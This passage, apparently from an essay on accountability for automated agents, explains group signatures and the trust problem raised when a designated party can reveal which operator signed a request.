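Group signatures offer a compromise. Any member of a group can sign anonymously, but a designated party can reveal who made a particular signature. An anchor with that power could name the firm when the shop complained, but it could also name the operator of the bot that tracks police activity when a government complained. Someone would have to decide which complaints justified naming an operator, and the operators with the most to fear from being named would have to trust that person before sending their first request.
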